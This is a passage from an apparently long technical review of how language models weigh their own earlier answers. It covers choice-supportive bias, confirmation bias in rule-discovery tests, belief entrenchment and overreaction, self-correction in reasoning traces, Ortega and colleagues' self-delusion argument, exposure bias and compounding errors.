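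The model first chooses between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers record its choice and its confidence, which they calculate from the scores for the two options and rescale to match its accuracy. They then send a new prompt containing the question, the model's first turn with either the original answer or "xx", and advice from a fictional second language model. The adviser agrees, disagrees or has its answer replaced by "xx", and the prompt gives the adviser's accuracy as a figure from 50% to 100%. The model then answers again, and the researchers record its new confidence in the option it chose first. They put 2,000 questions through all 36 combinations of first-turn display, advice and stated accuracy.

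A language model starting from a new prompt has no memory of an earlier answer, unlike a person whose answer has been hidden from them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows this with a model told to choose secretly among ten options. With no choice written in the context, every run had the same transcript and the same internal state, and the later answers spread across all ten options. When the experimenters let the model pick an option and put that pick in the context, its later preference followed the pick in about 99% of cases.

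The table gives Kumaran and colleagues' results. The last column is the average gap between the model's final confidence in its first choice and the confidence it would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer | Answers changed | Gap from ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | about 12% | +0.001 |
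| None | Shown | 0% | +0.210 |
| Agrees | Hidden | near 0% | +0.051 |
| Agrees | Shown | 0% | +0.090 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85.0% | −0.300 |
| Disagrees | Shown | 39.2% | +0.086 |

Overall, the model changed 32.5% of its answers when it could not see them and 13.1% when it could. (The 12% in the first row follows from the 32.5% average.) Kumaran and colleagues call the difference a choice-supportive bias.

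### When keeping the first answer is rational

Without advice, the model has no new evidence, so an ideal reasoner would always keep its answer. The zero in the second row is therefore correct, and the 12% in the first row reflects random sampling and small changes of wording. The error is in the confidence, which rose by 21 percentage points only because the answer was visible. Counting the same evidence twice can produce such a rise. For example, a model that is 80% confident would become 94% confident if it treated its own answer as a second, independent source with 80% accuracy.

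Contrary advice does call for an update. If the model's confidence in its first answer is p and the adviser's accuracy is q, Bayes' rule gives

new confidence = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

When there are two options and an adviser disagrees with the model, the model should keep its answer if its confidence exceeds the adviser's accuracy. For example, if the model is 80% confident and the adviser is 70% accurate, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, but it should keep its answer because that is still above one half.

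Gemma switched answers far too easily when its first answer was hidden. With an adviser that was 50% accurate, it switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 77%. That threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70%. The ideal thresholds are 50%, 60% and 70%. An adviser with 50% accuracy should get no weight, because it is no better than a coin toss. On average, contrary advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model showed no confirmation bias under these conditions, though with the first answer visible its confidence was already too close to the maximum for a fair test.

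The model's overconfidence from seeing its own first answer partly offsets its oversensitivity to criticism. When the advice disagreed, the model's confidence was much closer to the ideal with its first answer shown (+0.086) than with it hidden (−0.300). Removing the first answer from the context removes the overconfidence but leaves nothing to offset the oversensitivity.

Keeping an answer can also be rational because of the work behind it. After a long calculation, the answer may be the only part of that work still in the context, and it could well deserve more trust than a quick second attempt. By contrast, a one-letter answer about a latitude contains only what the model could produce again from the question. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model treats its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it. This would be sensible after a long calculation, but in the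 latitude test it would mean counting the same evidence twice.

### What the shown-against-hidden comparison isolates

The comparison isolates the effect of showing the model its answer, but several processes could produce that effect, the simplest being copying. Kumaran and colleagues tested for copying with an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced the model's displayed answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these substituted answers and 8.8% of its own, so it was not just repeating what it saw.

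The bias could also arise because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the network. To test this, the team invented cities and put 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts, like the first answer, appeared as text there. The bias remained, with 17.2% of first answers changed when they were shown and 33.2% when they were hidden.

The most informative control attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size and changed nothing else. Gemma then changed 31.3% of answers when they were hidden and 33.2% when they were shown. This difference was not significant, so the choice-supportive bias had disappeared. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) reports a related effect. Presenting a model's answer as user input while asking the model for its confidence reduced overconfidence and improved calibration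 by up to 26%.

Plain anchoring does not easily explain this, since the same letter was in the context either way. A rational reasoner would also do the reverse and give more weight to another model's answer, because another model's agreement is new evidence and one's own answer is not. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a drive for self-consistency. But training on conversations in which speakers usually stand by what they have said could produce the same pattern without any mechanism that protects the answer, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

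It is also unclear how widely the result holds. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see those answers, but both are now old models, and o1-preview answered only 150 questions per condition. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on 150 questions, comparing conversations that built on the model's earlier answers with independent repetitions. The effect on confidence differed between models.

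## Confirmation bias in testing, weighing evidence and checking work

The term "confirmation bias" covers at least three things. In the café sum, suppose a model believes that 72 − 15 is 67. It might choose a test that this wrong answer would pass anyway, such as checking that the final £134 is even. It might weigh evidence unfairly, for instance by dismissing a calculator's 57 as a typing error. Or it might check its finished working and approve it without finding the mistake. A model can do one of these without the others, and each needs its own kind of experiment.

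### Choosing what to test

In 1960, Peter Wason ran the classic experiment on how people choose tests. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it and then adapts it to language models. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. They proposed other triples, heard whether each one fitted, and stated the rule when they felt ready. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six people got it right at the first attempt, and 21 got it right eventually.

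Someone who suspects "even numbers going up in twos" may try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24. Both triples fit the rule, but they would also fit if the rule were much broader. Trying a triple that the guess rules out, such as 1-2-3, would have shown that the guess was too narrow. Wason therefore calculated the ratio of tests that contradicted each person's current guess to tests that agreed with it. The ratio was 1.79 among people whose first stated rule was right and 0.24 among the rest.

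In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected to treating a low ratio as bias. They used the term "positive test strategy" for trying cases that one expects to fit the rule, and pointed out that such tests can refute a guess. Suppose the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "even numbers going up in twos". The triple 1-5-9 fits the guess but gets a "no", so the guess is wrong. The triple 9-5-1 would also get a "no", but the guess predicts that answer, so the test could not refute it. Only positive tests can refute a guess that is too broad, as this one is. If the guess is too narrow, refuting it takes a negative test, which tries a case outside the guess.

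Often the guess and the true rule overlap only partly. Suppose that, out of 10,000 possible cases, the guess and the rule each cover 100 and share 50. A random case from inside the guess refutes it half the time. A random case from outside refutes it only if it is one of the 50 that the guess misses, which happens about once in 200 tries. When few cases satisfy the rule, it is therefore often better to test a case that one expects to fit.

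### Language models on the rule-discovery task

Jhaveri and colleagues started each game with a triple that fitted four rules, including the hidden one. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits the rules "all prime", "all positive", "in non-increasing order" and "at least one prime". In each of 45 rounds, the model stated a guess and then proposed a triple to test. It was told whether the triple fitted the hidden rule, but never whether its guess was right. A second language model turned each guess into a short program, which was used to check whether the next triple fitted the guess. The team tested eight models, three of them both with and without thinking, and ran 80 games on each of the eleven set-ups.

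With the standard instructions, every set-up proposed more tests that agreed with its guess than tests that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, meaning that 12% to 42% of tests contradicted the guess. Qwen3-8B without thinking had the lowest success rate, at 6% of games, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 73%. Across models and prompts, higher ratios correlated with more success, and the correlation was statistically significant.

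A correlation across models is weak evidence that better testing leads to better guesses, since a more capable model may do both better. The three Qwen3 models allow a closer comparison, and among them the relationship is reversed.

| Model | Games solved, thinking off | Games solved, thinking on | Ratio, thinking off | Ratio, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
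| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With thinking on, all three models solved more games while choosing a larger share of confirming tests. Within one set-up, the ratio doesn't differ consistently between solved and unsolved games either. With the standard instructions, QwQ-32B had a ratio of 0.66 in the games it solved and 0.31 in the others, but Qwen3-14B in thinking mode had ratios of 0.13 and 0.19. GPT-4o solved 11% of its games, all with its opening guess, so its tests contributed nothing to its score.

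Klayman and Ha's objection also applies to some of the games. Jhaveri and colleagues followed Wason's measure because their hidden rules were generally broad, and "at least one number is odd" fits seven eighths of all triples in their range. But "all three are cubes" fits only 729 of the 8 million triples. A model that had this guess and proposed triples at random would score a ratio of about 11,000 and learn almost nothing, so a higher ratio isn't always better.

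The measure also assumes that a model has one guess at a time. When the team resampled 100 of Qwen3-8B's guesses from the same point in the game, the new guesses agreed with the original about 82% of the time, so the stated guess is usually the main one. But a model that states "all even" while also considering "going up in twos" could propose 2-4-10, which fits only the first. The measure counts this as a confirming test, even though the test distinguishes between the two ideas.

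The best evidence that running confirming tests lowers the models' success is that prompts to consider opposites raised the thinking models' average success from 42% to 56%. The preference for confirming tests is well established on this task, but it is less clear how many of the failures it explains. The preference also varies with the task. When the models had to work out which objects switched on a machine, the standard ratios ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

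### How a prior answer shapes the reasoning

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied what happens when a model already leans towards an answer before it starts reasoning. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, on multiple-choice questions. To find the leaning, they computed the probability that each model gave to every option when it had to answer directly. They measured its strength with normalized entropy:

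entropy = −(1/log n) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here n is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability of option i. The entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when the options are equally likely. With five options, one at 90% and the others at 2.5% each, the entropy is about 0.29.

They then examined the reasoning and how the model used it. On questions about everyday life, when Mistral-7B strongly favoured one answer, it wrote shorter reasoning that said more about that answer and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. This reasoning more often led back to the original answer, and its quality had less effect on the final choice. Reasoning lowered the model's accuracy on these questions from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it on algebra word problems from 21.7% to 34.3%.

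These are correlations, and an unbiased reasoner would produce some of them too. A reasoner that is sure of an answer, and usually right when sure, has little reason to discuss the alternatives at length.

Wan and colleagues found more direct evidence by swapping reasoning between models. They gave Mistral-7B reasoning written by OLMo2-7B, and the reverse, on questions where the reasoning supported a different answer from the one the model reading it had favoured. They kept only reasoning that contained enough information to settle the question. When the model's preference was weak, it adopted the answer the reasoning supported in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on the models and the questions, compared with only 38% to 51% when its preference was strong.

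As with contrary advice, a rational reader should resist an opposing argument more when the reader is more confident in its own answer. The swap therefore shows that prior answers have an influence, but whether that influence is too strong depends on how accurate the confident answers were and how good the arguments were.

### The martingale test

One test looks at many changes of belief together, without judging each argument. It relies on the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the belief a reasoner expects to hold after seeing the evidence equals their current belief.

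Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7. A weather app predicts rain on 80% of the days before wet weather and 30% of the days before dry weather. The chance that it will predict rain is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If it does, the belief should rise to 0.56/0.65, or about 0.86. If it doesn't, the belief should fall to 0.14/0.35, or 0.40. Weighted by how likely each result is, the two beliefs average 0.65 × 0.86 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.70, the starting belief. Someone who expects their belief to average 0.8 after checking the app should therefore already believe 0.8.

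Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn it into a regression over many questions:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

The slope β₁ is the score. It should be zero if prior beliefs don't predict the direction of the next change. Suppose that beliefs starting at 0.3 end on average at 0.2, and beliefs starting at 0.7 end at 0.8. The changes are −0.1 and +0.1, and the priors are 0.4 apart, so the slope is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A positive slope means beliefs move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

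### Entrenchment while reasoning

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions covered forecasts from prediction sites, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference should accept a paper. The models reasoned step by step under three conditions: with no added instruction, when asked to think critically, and when asked to stick to their first view. GPT-4o then gave the belief expressed at each stage of the reasoning a score from 0 to 1.

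The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instruction. Over a single step of reasoning, it averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on opinions. With a slope of 0.103, a belief that starts at 0.9 moves 0.04 further upwards than one that starts at 0.5. If this compounded over five steps, the gap between them would widen by 63%. Asking for critical thinking hardly helped. Across all the tests, including debates, the slope averaged 0.072 with that request and 0.075 with no instruction.

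Debate gave less consistent results. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecast, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

A positive slope can have causes other than confirmation bias. The property holds for a reasoner whose starting beliefs match how often things happen. Suppose a model is too cautious, so that events it rates at 0.7 happen 90% of the time and events it rates at 0.3 happen 10% of the time. If it then learned every outcome, its beliefs would end on average at 0.9 and 0.1, and the slope would be 1 even though it had updated perfectly. Writing conventions could also contribute, since writers often begin tentatively and end with a firm conclusion. GPT-4o scored the confidence expressed in the text, so its scores could reflect this convention rather than a growing belief.

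He and colleagues found that set-ups whose slopes were further from zero made worse forecasts. This counts against the first of these explanations, because steeper slopes should go with better forecasts if reasoning merely corrected excessive caution. They didn't find the same link for decisions on papers, and they attribute its absence to noise in those decisions. They compared whole set-ups, so the result can't show that entrenchment caused the worse forecasts.

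### Overreaction to new data

In September 2026, Akke, Yang and colleagues reported the opposite result in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best combination of ingredients in seven sets of published experiments. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of experiments and saw the results. The researchers varied how much background the model received. One version gave the real chemical names, while the barest replaced them with unrelated everyday words so that the model couldn't use its knowledge of chemistry.

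The researchers measured beliefs in two ways. They had a language model read each reasoning trace and estimate how likely the writer thought it was that each ingredient belonged to the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from the batches the models proposed. The two measures agreed fairly well (r = 0.76).

Akke and colleagues corrected the slope for measurement error, which pushes it downwards. If a prior belief is read as too high by chance, the next reading will usually be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen. For a model whose beliefs never change, with independent errors in each reading, the regression gives

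slope = −(variance of the errors) / (variance of the beliefs + variance of the errors)

If the errors have a quarter of the variance of the beliefs, the slope is −0.25/1.25 = −0.2, which looks like overreaction even though nothing has changed. Such errors can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, because they would have made those slopes smaller.

Even after the correction, the slopes were negative in every round and in every version of the task. A second measure compares how far beliefs moved with how much uncertainty the movement removed. In its standard form, movement is the squared change in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). A belief that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 moves by 0.16 and removes 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 of uncertainty, so the two are equal, as they should be on average. The models' beliefs moved by more than the uncertainty they removed, and changed about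 three times as much after the first results as in later rounds.

The obvious difference between the two studies is that the models He and colleagues tested received no new results while they reasoned, whereas those in the biochemical task received some in every round. Both findings can therefore be true, with models becoming entrenched as they reason and overreacting when they get new information. Similarly, Gemma 3 in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment became overconfident when it saw its own answer and overreacted when an adviser disagreed. But the biochemical task used none of the models that He and colleagues tested, so a difference between older and newer models could also partly explain the contrast.

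The biochemical task also shows that models can choose narrow tests without having entrenched beliefs. The models gave new data too much weight, yet they kept proposing combinations close to ones already in the context. With reasoning on, their proposals stayed closer to earlier combinations than those of every statistical method in the comparison except one, which changes a single ingredient of the best combination so far. Exploration came up in their reasoning traces 92% of the time, but a stated intention to explore barely predicted how new the proposed experiments were. Akke and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in finding the uncertain parts of the search space.

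### Checking finished work

In the traces that Kang and colleagues collected on five sets of mathematics problems, mostly less than 2% of reflections replaced a wrong answer with a right one, which can look like the clearest sign of confirmation bias. But that share depends on how often there was anything to correct:

corrective share = share of checks that follow a wrong answer × repair rate

Suppose a model makes 1,000 checks, of which 200 follow a wrong answer, and 20 of those 200 correct it. The corrective share is 20/1,000, or 2%, but the repair rate is 20/200, or 10%. If only 20 of the 1,000 checks had followed a wrong answer, the same 2% would mean the model had corrected every error.

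Even a repair rate of 10% can't show bias without a baseline, which is how often the model solves the same 200 questions in a fresh context with about as much reasoning as the check used. If that baseline is also 10%, the model's earlier answers did no measurable harm, and the questions are probably too hard for it. If the baseline is 40%, something about having the earlier answer in the context is lowering the model's success rate. Kang and colleagues collected 32 traces for each AIME question, so data of this kind could supply part of the baseline.

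Their accuracy figures show how much the repair rate depends on difficulty. On MATH500, the easiest of the five sets, Qwen3-8B's first candidate answer was right 92.2% of the time and its final answer 97.4%, a net repair of two thirds of the answers that were wrong at first. On AIME 2024, accuracy went from 81.7% to 82.1%, a net repair of about 2%. The MATH500 figure may be too high, because human reviewers rejected about 6% of the candidate answers the extraction program picked out, and some apparent corrections could be the program's mistakes. Still, a model that only approved its own work would not show such a gain.

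The models also checked more on easier problems, where there was less to correct. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH500, the easier benchmark, and 4.3 on AIME 2024. The pooled figures therefore include many checks of already correct answers to easy problems, which lowers the share of checks that are corrective. The checks still helped somewhat: when Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

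### What models learn from examples of checking

Kang and colleagues also asked whether models learn to correct themselves from examples. They took correct reasoning traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made training sets by cutting the traces after the first, second or a later appearance, up to the sixth. Each set had the same number of tokens, so the sets with more checking covered fewer problems. They trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

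Models trained on the traces with the most checking scored 4.05 points higher on average than models trained on those with the least. Better first candidate answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later reflection added 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which improves its first attempt at new problems.

These traces contained plenty of checking but weren't selected to include corrected mistakes. In a second experiment, the researchers chose about 6,000 problems for which they had both a trace that corrected an error and a trace that only confirmed right answers. They trained the same two models on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% correcting traces, then measured the repair rate for a single check, meaning how often a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one. Training on examples of correction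 did not make either model noticeably better at correcting. Llama's repair rate was 5.0% with no correcting traces and 5.3% with only correcting traces, while Qwen's was 4.1% and 3.6%.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. It raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 4.6 points in one with 32 billion, while the contribution of later reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. These small increases could still hide a slight improvement in the share of errors that reflection repairs, because better first answers leave fewer errors to repair, and the remaining ones are probably harder.

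### When a first guess prolongs checking

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that checking can become longer when the model's answer conflicts with a guess it would have made without reasoning. This suggests that checking does more than approve an answer, which should be short. To obtain the guesses, they ended the model's thinking before it began and made it answer at once, 64 times per question. They then compared these guesses with the answer the model reached after normal reasoning.

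For three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, Dang and colleagues split the questions in half by how far the guesses lay from the reasoned answer. On counting letters, logic puzzles and AIME 2024, reasoning was 21% to 43% longer in the half with the greater conflict between the two. Because harder questions might cause both bad guesses and long reasoning, they also checked how far into the trace the first answer appeared. Within a task, this point hardly varied with the degree of conflict, so the extra length came mostly after the model had an answer.

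They also removed the question from the context as soon as the 14-billion-parameter model reached an answer. The remaining reasoning became 31% to 53% shorter, and accuracy changed little, from 73.4% to 72.9% on one letter-counting set and from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024. This can't isolate the effect of the guess, because a model without the question also has less to check against. In a second intervention, they trained particular guesses into the model. Wrong guesses lengthened its reasoning and correct ones shortened it, which is better evidence that the guess itself matters.

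The extra checking is worthwhile when the quick estimate is usually good, because a disagreement is then a reason to doubt the careful calculation. When counting letters in Chinese-language prompts, DeepSeek-R1 guessed right for 56% of the words, so a disagreement carried some information. On AIME 2024 it guessed right for only 3% of the questions, so a disagreement gave almost no reason to doubt the calculation. If a model checks longer after such disagreements, the amount of checking depends on a nearly worthless guess, and answers that happen to match the guess get less.

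## Why a sequence model can mislead itself with its own output

In Kumaran and colleagues' latitude test, showing Gemma 3 its own first answer was enough to raise its confidence by 21 percentage points. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues offer one explanation in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), an earlier theoretical paper. They argue that a model trained to predict what knowledgeable people do can wrongly treat its own guesses as signs of knowledge.

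People's actions often reveal what they know. A passenger who can't see the road can infer from the driver's braking that something is in the way. A model trained on recordings of drivers, without their view of the road, would learn the same inference, which is sound as long as a person is driving. If the model then drives, and brakes only because that action was randomly sampled, it will still infer that there is an obstacle, although nobody has seen one, an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

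### The prize-or-frog game

Ortega and colleagues' main example is a game with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and opens a box. The model trains on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. In the paper the expert never picks the wrong box. They note that the argument also holds for a fallible expert, so the example here assumes one who is right 90% of the time.

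Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box chosen and o its contents. Someone who sees the expert choose box 1 should conclude, before it opens, that

p(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now the model chooses the box instead of the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 0.5 and draws one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it again gives box 1 a probability of 0.9, which implies winning nine games in ten. It will win only about five in ten, because its choice had nothing to do with the prize and the right probability is still 0.5.

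### Conditioning and intervening

The error comes from confusing conditioning with intervening. Conditioning means updating on the observation that a variable has some value. Intervening means setting the variable to that value, which statisticians write as do(a), using the do-operator. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with a sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, so seeing the sprinkler run is evidence about the season. Switching it on yourself gives you no evidence about the season, though the pavement still gets wet. An intervention cuts the link between a variable and its usual causes but leaves its effects in place.

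In the game, the prize's location normally causes the expert's choice. Once the box is open, the two ways of updating give

p(θ | a, o) = p(θ) p(a | θ) p(o | θ, a) / Σ p(θ′) p(a | θ′) p(o | θ′, a)

p(θ | do(a), o) = p(θ) p(o | θ, a) / Σ p(θ′) p(o | θ′, a)

The sums run over every possible location θ′. The intervention removes p(a | θ), the probability that someone who knew the location would have made this choice. It keeps p(o | θ, a), so the model can still learn from the results of its action.

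Opening the box reveals where the prize is, and after that the two formulas agree. When results are noisy, the delusion can last. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing, its belief that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it counts its own choice as an expert's, the belief rises to 33% instead. The choice multiplies the odds of arm 3 over any other arm by six, while the missing reward only divides them by three, so each unrewarded pull makes the model more confident that arm 3 is the best.

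The paper shows three runs of 20 pulls for each method. With conditioning, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. In one of them, the model pulled arm 3 19 times and collected five rewards, which is the average for a wrong arm. With intervention, the model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

### Self-delusion in conversation

The argument carries over to language models because people write with knowledge that their text leaves out. Suppose a user writes x₁, the model writes x₂ and the user writes x₃. According to Ortega and colleagues, the model should choose its next words from p(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃). A model that doesn't distinguish its own words from the user's will use p(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) instead, and will treat x₂ as if it came from someone who had that knowledge. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps returning to cheeseburgers,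 although the customer has told it that the menu is tacos. The two formulas should give similar results if the conversation already supplies the missing knowledge, for example because the customer has pasted in the whole menu.

A model can safely condition on its own words if it only has to produce text that resembles its training data. A perfect predictor that samples this way will write passages with the same frequencies as in that data. In the prize-or-frog game, a model that also invented the contents of the box would write stories in which the player wins nine times out of ten, just as in the records. Conditioning on its own words causes problems when a real box supplies the next observation, or when a reader needs the text to be true.

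### Training a model to discount its own choices

Ortega and colleagues propose two training signals for a model whose own choices determine how each game continues. The signal for observations comes from the game, and the signal for actions comes from an expert who knows θ.

For observations, the paper uses what it calls factual teaching. The model predicts what the box contains, then sees the contents, and its loss depends on the probability it gave them. For actions, the paper uses counterfactual teaching. The model predicts how likely the expert is to choose each box, then samples its own choice and continues from there. The expert reveals what they would have chosen at that point, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to that choice, whatever the model itself chose.

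The network learns the effect of the do-operator from training, so nobody has to program it in. During training, the model opens box 1 in half the games, regardless of where the prize is, and finds the prize there in half of those games. It learns to predict 0.5 because that gives the lowest loss.

Recorded demonstrations can supply factual teaching but not counterfactual teaching. If the model opens box 1 and the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording can't show what happens next. The continuation can't be taken from another recording, because the prize may have been elsewhere in that game. Collecting more recordings doesn't solve the problem, which Ortega and colleagues describe as open. Conversation adds another difficulty because either party could write any given passage, so the model would have to learn to handle it both as its own output and as the other party's. Three binary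 symbols allow 8 histories, but 64 if the model must also track who wrote each symbol. The role labels in a modern chat supply that information, but a model still has to learn how to use it.

### Agents simulated by predictive models

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory and offers a remedy that needs no expert during the correction. In one of its examples, a language model doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then treats the guess in its context as if it came from someone who knew the author, and builds on it in later text.

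Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy on a small transformer playing a padlock game. The player flips switches to match a 15-bit code, of which ten bits never change and five vary from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and never needed a second try. The model therefore learned to expect the lock to open after it flipped the variable switches, although it could only guess their settings. The researchers then let it play, labelled each attempt by whether the lock had opened, and trained it further on those attempts. The model became much more accurate at predicting whether it had succeeded, with the divergence between its predicted probabilities and the true ones falling from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

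This seems to conflict with a warning in Ortega and colleagues' paper that a language model retrained on a corpus containing its own text will only confirm its delusions. The difference is that the new training data in the padlock game was labeled with how each guess turned out, whereas a web page that repeats a model's guess about Maxwell usually has no such label.

The paper also describes a related problem, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the model chooses as if a less competent player will make its later moves. In one game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. A model trained on their games and told to play like a winner will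 therefore start with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it will always pick two more diamonds and win when it does.

Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this. The share of games that open with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on the best strategy, provided the model starts with some chance of making every move. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised a small model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, although their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily.

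### Exposure bias

Two other explanations for errors in long outputs are easy to confuse with self-delusion. The first is exposure bias, which *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) defines as the mismatch between training a model only on correct contexts and having it generate from its own output. One error can then produce a kind of text that was rare in training, where the model predicts badly and makes another error.

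Self-delusion can occur even in familiar contexts. The training records of the prize-or-frog game include many players opening box 1, and the model accurately predicts what follows for those players. A larger network or more of the same data can therefore reduce exposure bias but not self-delusion. The remedies for the two problems do look similar. In an older algorithm called DAgger, an expert also says what to do in situations that the learner has reached by itself, but the purpose is to make those situations familiar.

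Exposure bias may also be milder than researchers once feared. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had a 16-layer model continue Wikipedia articles from prefixes written by either humans or the model itself. Human prefixes improved the continuations by less than 1% on five measures of quality and variety, and the gap didn't grow substantially as the prefix grew from 20 to 60 tokens. The model even wrote fairly good text after a prefix of shuffled words. These were small, old models, and the measures didn't penalize fluent text for being false.

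Later theory also treats exposure bias as avoidable in principle. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that growing errors may come from imperfect learning rather than from next-token prediction itself. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines the harder case in which no setting of the model fits the data exactly. Even then, growing errors are avoidable in principle, but efficient training methods can reduce them only to a limited extent.

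### Compounding errors

The other explanation is simple arithmetic. If each of n steps goes wrong with probability e, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chance of success is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of getting every step right falls below one half at 69 steps and to 37% at 100. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument about language models to a 2023 post by Yann LeCun, who considered such models doomed for long outputs. In this argument, the model can fail without misinterpreting anything, because it has many chances to make an error. In the prize-or-frog game, by contrast, picking a box at random is not an error, and the mistake lies in what the model then infers.

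The formula assumes that steps fail independently, each with the same probability whatever happened before, and that no later step can undo an error. A model that can recover breaks this assumption, because whether the working is right at one step then depends on whether an earlier error is still standing and whether the model repairs it. Suppose that the model repairs a standing error with probability r at each step. The chance that the working is right after n steps becomes

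r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] · (1 − e − r)ⁿ

When r is zero, this reduces to the original formula. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the probability levels off at about 91% instead of falling towards zero. Even a repair rate of 1% per step gives 57% after 100 steps, compared with 37% without repair.

Errors are also unlikely to be equally common or serious at every token. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context and that most of the rest are nearly safe. For 1,000 tokens with a 1% error rate, the original formula gives a success rate of 0.004%. If only 90 of those tokens can go seriously wrong, the success rate rises to 40%. They haven't fitted their model to a benchmark, so these numbers only show how much the result depends on the assumed number of risky tokens.

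Dependence can also make matters worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each earlier error raises the chance of the next, so that the error rate grows with every step. And having the means to recover doesn't guarantee recovery. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because they examined only failures, the figures can't show how often such systems do recover. (Ord once proposed a constant failure rate for agents on long tasks, which gives the same falling curve, but Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has since withdrawn it.)

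### How far a model should trust its own reasoning

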